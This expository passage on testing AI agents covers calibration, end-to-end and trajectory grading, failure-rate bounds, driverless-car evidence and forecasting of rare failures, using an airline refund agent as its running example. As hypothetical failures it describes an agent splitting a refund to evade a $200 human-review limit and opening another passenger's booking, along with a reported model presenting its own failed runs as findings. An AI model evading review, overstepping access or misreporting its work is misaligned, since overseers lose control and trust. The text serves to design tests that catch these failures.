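The guarantee assumes that the cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that the 99 old cases and the new one were equally likely to come in any order. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the right answer. In general, with n old cases and a permitted error rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest old score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. The set then contains the right answer with probability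 at least 1 − α.

This argument holds even if the model is poor. A poor model gets larger sets, and a useless one may get all three answers nearly every time. The size of the set is therefore informative, and the airline might decide to pay automatically whenever the set contains only one answer.

The guarantee applies to the average over all cases, so it does not cover that decision. Suppose 40% of cases produce a set with all three possible answers, which always contains the right one, and the other 60% produce a single answer. If 90% of all sets contain the right answer, only about 83% of the single answers are right. The airline would have to measure the accuracy of automatic payments separately.

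Because the guarantee is an average, it can also fail when the mix of cases changes. Suppose the sets contain the right answer for every simple ticket but for only half of those with connecting flights. If connecting flights make up a fifth of the cases, the overall rate is the promised 90%. In a week of storms they might make up half, and the rate would fall to 75% even though the model and the threshold had not changed. The airline would notice this distribution shift only if someone kept checking answers during the storms.

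Agents make the method harder to apply. A refund decision has three possible answers, but an agent that writes a letter or repairs a program could produce any number of acceptable results, so someone has to decide what the set should contain. If a language model supplies the answers treated as correct for the old cases, its mistakes affect the threshold, and the guarantee then covers only agreement with that model. An agent with a memory can break the assumption of exchangeability even if the passengers don't change, because a note it writes in the first case may affect its decision in the hundredth.

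## End-to-end evaluation of the assembled system

Calibration makes a verdict on one refund decision more reliable, but several parts and people still have to act before the passenger receives money or a travel credit. An end-to-end evaluation runs the assembled system on whole requests. Testers must first decide which people and programs count as part of the system, and whether to judge the final result, the steps that led to it, or both.

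### Where the system ends

Suppose the airline's testers write 300 refund requests, each with a booking number, the time of cancellation and a clear question. They send these through the search tool, the model, the checker and a copy of the payment tool, and the system refunds the right amount in 96% of cases. This result is evidence of how the software handles complete requests.

Real passengers write things like "I cancelled yesterday, where is my money?", and the agent has to get the missing facts from them. A passenger may misremember the time of booking, or accept a travel credit thinking it is cash. If the system boundary includes passengers, these cases count as system failures. Passengers can also raise the score, for example by noticing that the agent has opened the wrong booking.

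The narrow test takes few resources to run and is easy to repeat, so it suits comparing two versions of the software. Only the wide test can measure how often passengers get what the rules allow. A problem arises when testers measure inside the narrow boundary and the airline then makes a claim about the wide one.

Testers often leave people out of their tests because including them requires a different kind of research. Richard and colleagues list human supervision among four areas in which agents undermine established test methods, but they assess remedies for only the other three. Evidence about supervision depends on experiments with people, and the test practices they had collected included none.

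Whatever the boundary, Singapore AISI advises testers to access the system as its users do, with the same filters, tools and stored history, and to isolate it so that tests cannot affect live services. At the airline, the copy of the payment tool would record payments without sending money.

### The right refund by the wrong route

A passenger cancels a $380 ticket after 20 hours and is entitled to a full refund. The agent sends two payments of $190, and because each is below the $200 limit for human review, nobody checks them. A test that compares the total with the expected $380 passes this run, even though the agent has bypassed the airline's last protection against wrong refunds and could send a wrong amount the same way.

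*Outcome grading* checks only the state of the world after the run. A stricter version could catch the split payment by counting the ledger entries, but other violations don't change the final state. For example, if the agent had opened a stranger's booking to see how a similar case was decided, the database would look the same afterwards. Testers can find that step only by *trajectory grading*, which checks what the agent did during the run.

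Trajectory grading can also fail a good run. Singapore AISI recommends comparing an agent's tool calls with an exact sequence only if its workflow is fixed in advance. An agent that chooses its own path may reach the goal in a way the tester did not think of, so testers should check milestones instead, such as whether it updated a file correctly, whichever tool it used. The airline could write a few rules and leave everything else to the agent:

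- Before the payments on one booking exceed $200 in total, the reviewer must approve them.
- The agent may open only the booking of the passenger it is serving.
- Its closing message must agree with the payment tool's log.

Results on some of these rules should not be averaged. Singapore AISI suggests naming the failures that are unacceptable however well the system does overall, and fixing and retesting the system after any of them occurs. An agent that evades the reviewer in one run out of 300 would score 99.7% on that rule, but the airline would still have to find out why the agent did it.

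Few developers work this way yet. Huo and colleagues observe that monitoring software often records trajectories separately from the test suite. Developers read these records to find faults but rarely turn what they looked for into automatic checks. Reading all the records by hand is hardly possible, since a long run can exceed 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), most of them irrelevant to any given failure. A model can read them instead, but then its own error rate matters.

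The mistaken refund from the expired 48-hour page would break none of the listed rules, because each step was allowed. Outcome grading would catch it only if the expected answer came from a source other than the policy library. A tester who looked up the rule in the same library might find the same old page and mark the refund correct. Perkin-Elmer made a similar mistake when it approved Hubble's mirror using the same faulty device that had guided its shaping.

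### Medical advice with and without the public

A randomised trial of medical advice shows how much the choice of system boundary can change a test result. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 UK adults and gave each of them one or two of ten written scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the best action for each, and four other doctors listed the relevant conditions.

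The researchers randomly assigned each participant to work with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models.

| What the researchers measured | Share with at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| The model's answer when it received the whole scenario | 95% on average |
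| Anything the model mentioned while talking with a participant | 66% to 73%, depending on the model |
| The participant's final answer | below 34.5% for every model |

Participants without a model had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition as participants with one. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56% of cases on average. The four groups of participants did so in about 43%, with no significant difference between the groups. The control group was needed to tell whether the models had helped a little or not at all.

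The three measurements also show where the answers were lost. The loss between the first row and the second happened mostly because participants did not tell the models what they had read. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers studied closely, the opening message left out important information, and the participant supplied more symptoms later in only seven of these. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words; one got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

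The difference between the second and third rows comes from participants who had a relevant condition on their screens and did not use it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct. Participants then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 39% were correct, so they did hardly better than if they had chosen at random from the models' suggestions.

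Bean and colleagues also checked whether benchmark scores predicted how well people did with the models. They used 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, that covered the same conditions as the scenarios. The models usually passed, but their scores were largely unrelated to their users' performance. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions about a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right.

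The researchers also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 61% of conversations, far more often than people did, and how well they did on a scenario was unrelated to how well people did on it. They also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one.

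The trial's participants were not ill and received £2.25 each, so they may have taken less trouble than a worried patient would. The data also date from August to October 2024, and current models are much stronger. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether their users would benefit. Better models might ask for the missing symptoms, which would reduce the first loss. The second loss depends more on how people choose among suggestions, and doctors have shown a similar weakness. In one experiment that Bean and colleagues cite, physicians with a language model did only marginally better than physicians without one, and both did worse than the model alone.

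### Three kinds of test on one application

In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a testing programme built around the difference between a model and its use. ARIA combines three kinds of test. *Model testing* checks whether an application does what its developer claims. In *red teaming*, people try to make the application break its rules. In *field testing*, people use it as they ordinarily would.

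One of the pilot tasks was an application that discusses television series without giving away the plot. A model test might use a fixed list of questions. A red teamer might pretend to have seen the final episode already, and a field tester might only ask if the series is worth watching. If red teamers obtain a spoiler in 40% of attempts and field testers in 1%, the application has a weakness that people can exploit but that seldom affects ordinary users. A system can also fail more often in ordinary use than under attack, as with OpenAI's sycophantic update, which caused harm in friendly conversations.

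### At the top of an index, below standard at work

Even when the system being tested doesn't include its users, scores on separate questions can be a poor guide to how well it does whole pieces of work. The research group Epoch AI publishes the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale for comparing models, and also tests models on its own office work. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace, about the same background information as a new employee, and one attempt per task, without human help.

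The leaders of that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of Epoch's requirements for its employees, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). Astra was three points ahead on the index. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested the successors of both models and four other models on Epoch's work. None met the standard for employees, not even the two at the top of the index.

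An index score also averages over a model's different strengths, so it doesn't show what the model is good at. Lee breaks the index down by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Office work uses these abilities in different proportions, along with some that benchmarks barely cover because the results are hard to grade.

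One of the failures in October would be hard to find with separate questions. GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models. It set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Even if all its later steps had been competent, the report would still have been wrong.

A score of 65% is the share of requirements met and does not mean that two thirds of the work is done. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces of work if an employee had submitted it. EconoTimes' *Rox's Revenue Bench Finds Leading AI Models Fully Complete Only About 30%* (2026) reports a similar gap on 36 sales tasks designed by the software company Rox, where most leading models scored between 85% and 91% on average but fully completed only about 30%. This gap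 is plausible because an agent that meets each of ten independent requirements 90% of the time meets all ten only 35% of the time. Partial scores are useful for following progress, but someone deciding whether to hand over a task needs to know the share of runs that require no repair.

Epoch's average is also lower than a representative sample of its work would give, because the researchers removed a simple chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. The test leaves out colleagues, who could have read the draft and asked why so many runs had returned nothing. Adding people to the system lowered the result in the medical trial but would probably raise it here, so when a test leaves people out, testers cannot correct its result by a standard amount.

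### What a failed run costs to explain

End-to-end evaluations take a lot of work, and more of it goes into preparation and diagnosis than into the runs themselves. Bean and colleagues paid their participants about £3,000 in total, but the trial also needed seven doctors, three pilot studies and almost eight weeks of data collection, during which the models stopped responding in time and the researchers had to replace 98 participants. To learn why people did badly, they searched all 1,800 conversations for the names of medical conditions but studied only 30 in detail.

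Failures can also come from the test software. In *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) ran Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, on the retail tasks of τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks. In a pilot with the standard software, at least 30% of the runs ended in garbled exchanges between the model and its tools, and the software reported no error. A tester who looked only at the scores would have blamed the model. After the researchers rewrote the part of the software that assembles the conversation, they had no such errors in 600 runs.

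Testers also have trouble knowing when they have tested enough. For ordinary software, they can measure how much of the code their tests have run. Huo and colleagues report that no comparable accepted measure exists for agents, whose behaviour depends on which tools they use, in what order, and what is stored in their memory. Developers rely on their own judgement about which cases to include, so it is hard for two teams to compare how thoroughly they have tested.

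### How far apart two equal systems can score

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy set out to compare two ways for agents to warn each other about failed attempts. In one, each agent received a summary of earlier failures before it started. In the other, the surrounding software warned an agent whenever it was about to repeat a failed action. A third arrangement had no warnings. On the first attempt at a task, there were no earlier failures to warn about, so all three arrangements should have done equally well, and any difference between them would measure the noise in the test.

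They ran 100 tasks, then repeated the whole comparison.

| Comparison on first attempts | First series | Second series |
|---|---|---|
| No warnings against automatic warnings | 10 points | 0 points |
| Summary against automatic warnings | 18 points | −3 points |

The 18-point difference was statistically significant on a standard test, even after correcting for three comparisons. A team that had stopped after the first series could have published it as an improvement. Much of the variation probably came from the simulated customer, which was another copy of the model. Its opening message differed slightly from run to run and sent the conversation in a different direction.

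Kaliyev and Maryanskyy then found that seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents had reported gains below this level of noise. Richard and colleagues cite this result, but it is weaker than their citation suggests, because nobody reran the ten designs and the noise level comes from one model on one set of tasks. Smaller trials with another model and with airline tasks confirmed that the noise level does not carry over to other settings.

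Whether a difference between two arrangements is meaningful also depends on the number of tasks. In the comparison between no warnings and automatic warnings, the two arrangements got different results on 29% of the tasks. At that rate, two equally good arrangements would score within about 11 points of each other in 95% of comparisons with 100 tasks, and within about 3 points with 1,000 tasks. A gain of 5 points could therefore be due to chance in a study of 100 tasks, but probably not in one of 1,000. The count of seven is a good reason to ask those designers for repeated measurements, but it does not show that their designs fail.

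Kaliyev and Maryanskyy also recommend separately analyzing the runs in which the mechanism under test could affect the result. For their warnings, these were second attempts at tasks that had failed the first time. This removes irrelevant noise but also most of the data. Each comparison had only 8 to 17 tasks on which the two arrangements differed, too few to detect even a medium-sized improvement.

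Counting agents instead of runs does not solve the shortage, because agents that interact in a group, like the steps of a single run, are not independent observations. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026) studies groups of eight interacting copies of a model. The paper divides the number of agents by a *design effect*, which for groups of eight is 1 + 7 × ICC. The ICC, or intraclass correlation, measures how much more alike members of the same group are than members of different groups. It is 0 if they are no more alike and 1 if members of the same group are identical. With an ICC of 0.5, the design effect is 4.5, so the 80 agents in ten runs of eight are equivalent to about 18 independent observations. With an ICC of 1, they are equivalent to ten, one for each run.

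Runs made on the same occasion can also resemble each other. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) measured teams of coding agents in two sessions with the same settings and the same named version of the model. In one configuration, the teams exchanged 31.4 messages per run in one session and 2.0 in the other. Results from the two sessions were close when the task dictated how the agents had to work together, as in a chain where each agent needs the previous one's result, but differed more when the team could organise itself.

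Before testing a new arrangement of agents, the airline could therefore run the old one on the same 100 requests on several different days. If its results differ by eight points from one day to another, a five-point gain from the new arrangement in a test of the same size is no reason to switch.

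## How much a set of passed tests proves

A perfect score can also be luck. If the airline's agent fails once in 10,000 requests, it has about a 74% chance of passing 3,000 tests chosen at random from the kind of requests it will meet in use. Over a million requests, the same agent would make about 100 mistakes. Passing every test therefore limits how often the agent can plausibly fail, but does not show that it never fails. The calculations below assume that the tests contain the same mix of requests as real use, which is the most favourable case for the testers.

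### The rule of three

If the agent fails with probability p on each request, and the requests are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester looks for the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For a small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

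p ≈ 3/n

By the *rule of three*, if n independent trials produce no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. If the airline's refund agent completes 3,000 runs without a failure, the bound is one in 1,000, which still allows up to 1,000 failures in a million requests. To lower the bound to ten in a million, the airline would need 300,000 runs without a failure.

"95% confidence" means that if the true rate were above the bound, a clean record this long would occur less than 5% of the time. The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero. For 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/n. A single failure among the n trials raises the 95% bound to about 4.7/n, so one failure in 3,000 runs gives a bound of almost 1,600 failures per million runs.

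The rule is easy to misapply. If the checker notices only half of the agent's failures, the bound doubles to 6/n, because a clean record limits only the failures the checker notices. If the 3,000 requests are really 100 requests in 30 wordings each, the runs are not independent, and they may provide little more evidence than 100 trials, which would give a bound of 3%. The bound also applies to the average request, so the failure rate for a particular group can be higher. If 1% of passengers travel with an infant, the test contains about 30 such requests, and the airline can rule out only failure rates above about 10% for those passengers.

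### Failure rates too low to test

For systems that must almost never fail, the rule of three requires impractically long tests. Regulators of civil aircraft ask for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this requirement is not excessive, since even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. But to show with 95% confidence that a system meets the requirement, a tester would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

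Running many copies of a system at once does not shorten testing enough to make it practical. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies running continuously, testers would wait 114 years on average for the first failure. Such systems were so expensive that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

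Engineers have also tried to extrapolate from how a program improves as they fix bugs, using *reliability growth models*. Butler and Finelli applied one to a program whose chance of failing on each input had dropped from 98% to below 0.1% as programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft standard, and they would have to run the program for about 340,000 years to find the last one.

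Reliability improves more slowly as testing continues because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In the test records of a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Testers also can't assume that a repair has made the program better, since it may introduce a new fault. To be confident that it has not, they need another long run of the repaired version without failures.

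Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts with an observer's beliefs before the test and updates them with the results. If an observer starts with no opinion and sees T hours without failure, the probability of a further s hours without failure is T/(T + s). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another million is about 0.1%. For a 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours, the observer must already have seen a billion.

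The observer could start with a favourable opinion, but would need to justify it with evidence such as the developer's record. If a method of building software has met its target in all of its first ten uses, the same kind of calculation gives a probability of 11/12, or about 92%, that it will do so in the eleventh. Even this figure holds only if the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two programs are. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining such sources of evidence helps somewhat but leaves a gap of several orders of magnitude.

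One solution is to design the rest of the system so that it doesn't need such reliable software. Under British nuclear power guidelines at the time, engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so separate safety mechanisms had to provide any additional reliability required.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could expect to see a one-in-a-billion failure after about 1.3 years. The refund agent partly fits this description, because testers can run thousands of copies at once without waiting for passengers to cancel, but someone still has to judge the answers. Looking back after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed that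 cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the main doubt was now whether testers could trust the test software and the oracle. They also rejected a fixed numerical limit that other writers had attributed to them. The lowest failure rate testers can demonstrate depends on the system, the available evidence and the budget.

### How many miles for a driverless car

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, used this argument to calculate how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, or 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour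 would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Stronger claims require more miles:

| What the test should establish, with 95% confidence | Miles for deaths | Miles for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than human drivers', if no such event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is lower than human drivers', if it is in fact 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

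The second row is based on the number of deaths needed for a precise estimate. Estimating a rate to within 20% takes (1.96/0.2)², or 96 events, and at the human rate 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles. A safer car would have to drive even farther. The figure in the third row is calculated with a 20% risk that the test misses a real improvement. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving before they offered the cars to the public, and recommended other kinds of tests, pilot studies and rules that change as evidence arrives.

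### Evidence from before the test

The rule of three does not account for what engineers knew before the first mile of testing. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses *conservative Bayesian inference* to include some of that knowledge. An assessor needs to justify only one statement about the failure rate, rather than say how probable every possible rate is. The method then assumes the least favourable set of beliefs that fits that statement.

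Suppose the car has a simple safety system that can stop it, and engineers have verified that system so thoroughly that the assessor is 90% confident the car's death rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate. In the worst case consistent with that belief, there is a 90% probability that the rate is exactly a hundredth of the human rate and a 10% probability that it is just above the human rate. The odds that the car is at least as safe as human drivers are then 9 to 1 before any driving, and they must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence.

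Driving without a death is more likely with a safe car than with a dangerous one, so each mile without a death raises the odds that the car is safe. After n such miles, the odds grow by a factor of about e^(n × d), where d is the difference between the two cars' death rates per mile, about 1.08 × 10⁻⁸. The assessor needs a factor of 19/9, which takes 69 million miles, a quarter of the 275 million. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence has odds of 1 to 9 and needs a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles.

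Prior evidence can shorten the test, but the assessor has to defend the 90%. That figure is high for a new design, and the records of software methods that Littlewood and Strigini examined would not support it. The advantage also disappears once deaths occur. In an example with 43 deaths, Zhao and colleagues' method requires 79 billion miles to support a claim that ordinary statistics would support after five billion.

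Updating the software also weakens the evidence. After 69 million clean miles, an assessor who is 99% sure that the new version is no worse than the old one needs another 19 million. An assessor who is only 80% sure needs another 170 million, which is more than the first version needed from the start, because the strong prior evidence applied only to that version.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that a log that doesn't separate types of mistake can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use it conservatively. Their example is a safety monitor that decides when to override the car's planned movement. Its log may show four mistakes in 50,000 decisions without showing how many were needless interventions and how many were missed dangers. The airline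 should likewise record whether each mistake by its checker blocked a correct refund or passed a wrong one.

### What the driverless miles have settled

Ten years after Kalra and Paddock's report, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has nearly driven the first distance they gave. By the end of June 2026, it had counted about 271 million miles without a human driver in five American urban areas. Its cars had 55 fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in those areas, a reduction of 95%. These figures imply about three such crashes for Waymo's cars and about 58 for human drivers, whoever was at fault.

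Luck cannot explain a difference this large. With three crashes observed, the 95% upper bound on the expected number over this distance is about 7.8, less than a seventh of the human benchmark of 58. An average could hide a kind of crash in which the cars do worse, but Waymo's journal study of 56.7 million miles also found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists, and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. If the human benchmark is sound, these results settle for now that the cars do better than the average driver at avoiding serious crashes on the roads where they operate.

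The fleet has not yet driven far enough to be judged on deaths alone. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's lowest requirement, and a single death, whoever caused it, would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. According to Waymo (2026), the total was just over 220 million at the end of March, so the fleet now drives about 50 million miles a quarter. At that pace, reaching the 11 billion miles needed to detect a 20% reduction in deaths would take more than 50 years, although a larger reduction could be detected much sooner.

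Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance, and that catastrophic crashes are rare. The cars also share software, so one faulty update could affect thousands of them on the same day, whereas a human driver's mistake does not make other drivers repeat it. The mileage calculation treats each mile as an independent trial, so it cannot set a useful limit on the risk from a shared fault.

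The company also collected most of this evidence while carrying passengers. Kalra and Paddock were right that nobody could gather it before release, so whoever permitted the service had to decide with weaker evidence.

### Covering combinations of conditions

Random tests cover each situation about as often as it occurs in use, so they seldom cover rare ones. Testers can instead choose their cases. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) compares failure reports for medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database to find how many conditions have to coincide before software fails. One condition, or two together, triggered 70% to 97% of the failures, depending on the system, and no reported failure required more than six.

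If failures depend on so few factors, testers do not have to try every combination of all of them. A *covering array* is a set of tests in which every combination of any two factors, or any three or more if the tester prefers, appears at least once. For three factors with two values each, four tests cover every pair, where a complete set would take eight:

| Test | Ticket | Cancelled | Paid with |
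|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | direct flight | within 24 hours | card |
| 2 | direct flight | later | voucher |
| 3 | connecting flight | within 24 hours | voucher |
| 4 | connecting flight | later | card |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of their values. The saving grows quickly as factors are added. Ten yes-or-no factors have 1,024 complete combinations, but six tests are enough to cover every pair of values. The airline's five parts, with ten conditions each, have 100,000 complete combinations but only 1,000 pairs of conditions from different parts. Each full run tests ten of these pairs, so covering them all takes at least 100 runs, and a known construction does it in 121.

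Such a set can support a much stronger conclusion than the rule of three. If every failure depends on the values of at most two of the listed factors, and occurs whenever those values are present together, a program that passes all the tests has no failures left. Kuhn and colleagues limit this conclusion to software whose factors each have a small number of distinct values and whose behaviour does not depend on complicated sequences of events.

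An open-ended agent violates both. A passenger's message has no short list of possible values, and testers who reduce it to "polite" and "angry" may leave out the feature that matters. The order of tool calls matters too, and an agent that chooses among five tools at each of ten steps has almost ten million possible sequences. Because an agent's output is partly random, one run of each combination is not enough. If a combination causes a failure one time in five, testers need 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure.

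Covering arrays are still useful for the parts of an agent's situation that testers can list, such as its tools, permissions, customer types and the state of its database. The mistaken $380 refund came from only two conditions, an expired page in the library and a cancellation between 24 and 48 hours after booking. Tests covering all pairs of factors would have included that combination if someone had thought to make expired pages a factor.

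### Forecasting from near misses

A passed test usually hides how close the system came to failing. If a model refuses a dangerous request 999 times out of 1,000, a single test will almost certainly record a pass. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these near misses to forecast failures in a much larger number of requests. Their method has five steps:

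1. Collect a sample of queries, for example 900 attempts to get instructions for making a dangerous substance.
2. Put each query to the model many times and record the share of replies that contain the unwanted behaviour. This is the query's *elicitation probability*, p.
3. Convert each probability into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of queries scoring at least that high.
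5. Extend the line to a share of one in 90,000, read off the score and convert it back into a probability. This is the forecast for the worst of 90,000 queries.

If the scores from the third step fall on a straight line, the exponent of the worst query's elicitation probability shrinks by the same fraction with every tenfold increase in the number of queries. Testers can therefore predict a fairly effective attack from a sample in which every attack almost always failed. Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If it shrinks by a quarter again with each further factor of ten, the worst query in 10,000 should have a probability of about 10⁻²·²⁵, or one in 180, and the worst in 100,000 about one in 49.

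Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested the method on requests about ten chemical and nine biological substances. To save computing, they usually calculated the probability of one specific harmful reply directly from the model instead of sampling replies. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is a loose standard, since a forecast of 1% counts as accurate if the true value is anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. In a smaller trial with repeated sampling, the typical error was a factor of about 1.5.

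The direction of the errors also matters, because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. Across all comparisons of the worst query, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

A developer also needs to know the combined risk from many queries that are each unlikely to produce the behaviour. If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-50,000 chance of producing it, the chance that at least one does is about 86%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk, and the line through the top ten scores again did better than the bell curve.

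After 900 clean queries, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 300 failures in 90,000, whether or not the model came close to failing. The forecast is more informative because it uses more of what happened in each test, but it also assumes that the highest scores in the sample lie on the same line as the highest scores in use.

### A hidden kind of failure

Imagine that the refund agent has a fault that appears only when two passengers with the same name cancel the same flight within a minute of each other. It then sends both refunds to one card, every time. This happens in one request in a million. The chance that 10,000 random tests all miss it is:

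(1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 99.0%

If the fault affects one request in a million, the airline should expect it about ten times in ten million requests from the public. The chance that it occurs at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000, or about 99.995%. The probability that the tests miss the fault and the public then encounters it is therefore about 99%.

The rule of three remains correct in this case. After 10,000 runs without a failure, it puts the upper limit at 300 failures per million requests, and this fault causes one. Jones and colleagues' forecast can be badly wrong. If ordinary requests are all very far from failure, the line through their ten highest scores may predict that even the worst of ten million requests will fail only once in 10,000 attempts. But the request with the shared name fails every time, and none of the scores indicated that it would.

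Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, analysed this kind of error and looked for it in real data. They took chatbot users' messages that the dataset marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven Google and Alibaba models they tested. They explain that if a model's scores on common inputs reveal little about its scores on rare ones, no forecaster that sees only the common inputs can do better.

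They therefore changed the model instead of the forecaster, giving it extra training that brings its highest risk scores closer to a straight line. In one experiment, a small model had to keep a password secret, and a few rare prompts were especially good at extracting it. The training reduced the forecast's average squared error by a factor of about 60 and made the model much less likely to reveal the password, but the training data included those rare prompts. The airline could not train its agent this way against a coincidence of names that nobody had thought of.

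Random testing would take three million requests to have a 95% chance of triggering the fault at least once. A tester who suspected that shared names might cause trouble could write one request with shared names and find the fault on the first run.

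## Environments the system has never met

Suppose the airline collected the requests for its 3,000 clean test runs in June. In December a storm closes three airports at once. None of the requests came from such a day, so the rule of three can't bound the failure rate on it, and testing another 30,000 June requests would not change that.

### Three ways in which conditions can be new

A request can be new in itself. The airline might start selling tickets for loyalty points, and a passenger might then ask for the points back. Testers can prepare for *new inputs* like this if they hear of the change in time.

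In a *new combination*, every condition is familiar but the conditions have never occurred together. The testers may have tried requests in Spanish and requests about tickets on two airlines, but never a Spanish request about such a ticket. A covering array would include this pair if someone had listed both factors.

The system can also change its own environment, for example when passengers share a wording that brings up the expired 48-hour page. If 2% of passengers use that wording and the agent wrongly pays half of them, 1% of all requests go wrong. Once 20% use it, 10% go wrong, even though nobody has changed the agent or the library. No test before release could have sampled these requests, because passengers learned the wording from the agent's decisions.

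### From sampled conditions to the rest

The limit of testing follows in four steps:

1. A test shows how the system behaved in the conditions that the testers sampled.
2. To conclude anything about other conditions, they need a *linking assumption*, a claim that connects behaviour in the sampled conditions with behaviour elsewhere.
3. Tests cannot check that assumption in conditions where nobody has sampled anything.
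4. Nobody can sample some conditions of use before the system is in use.

For the conditions in step 4, confidence has to come from something other than tests. Two agents might handle all June requests identically, though only one of them copes with storms. If the airline owns one of these agents, it might put the odds at 4 to 1 that its agent copes with storms. After the agent passes a million June tests, the odds are still 4 to 1, because either agent would have passed them all.

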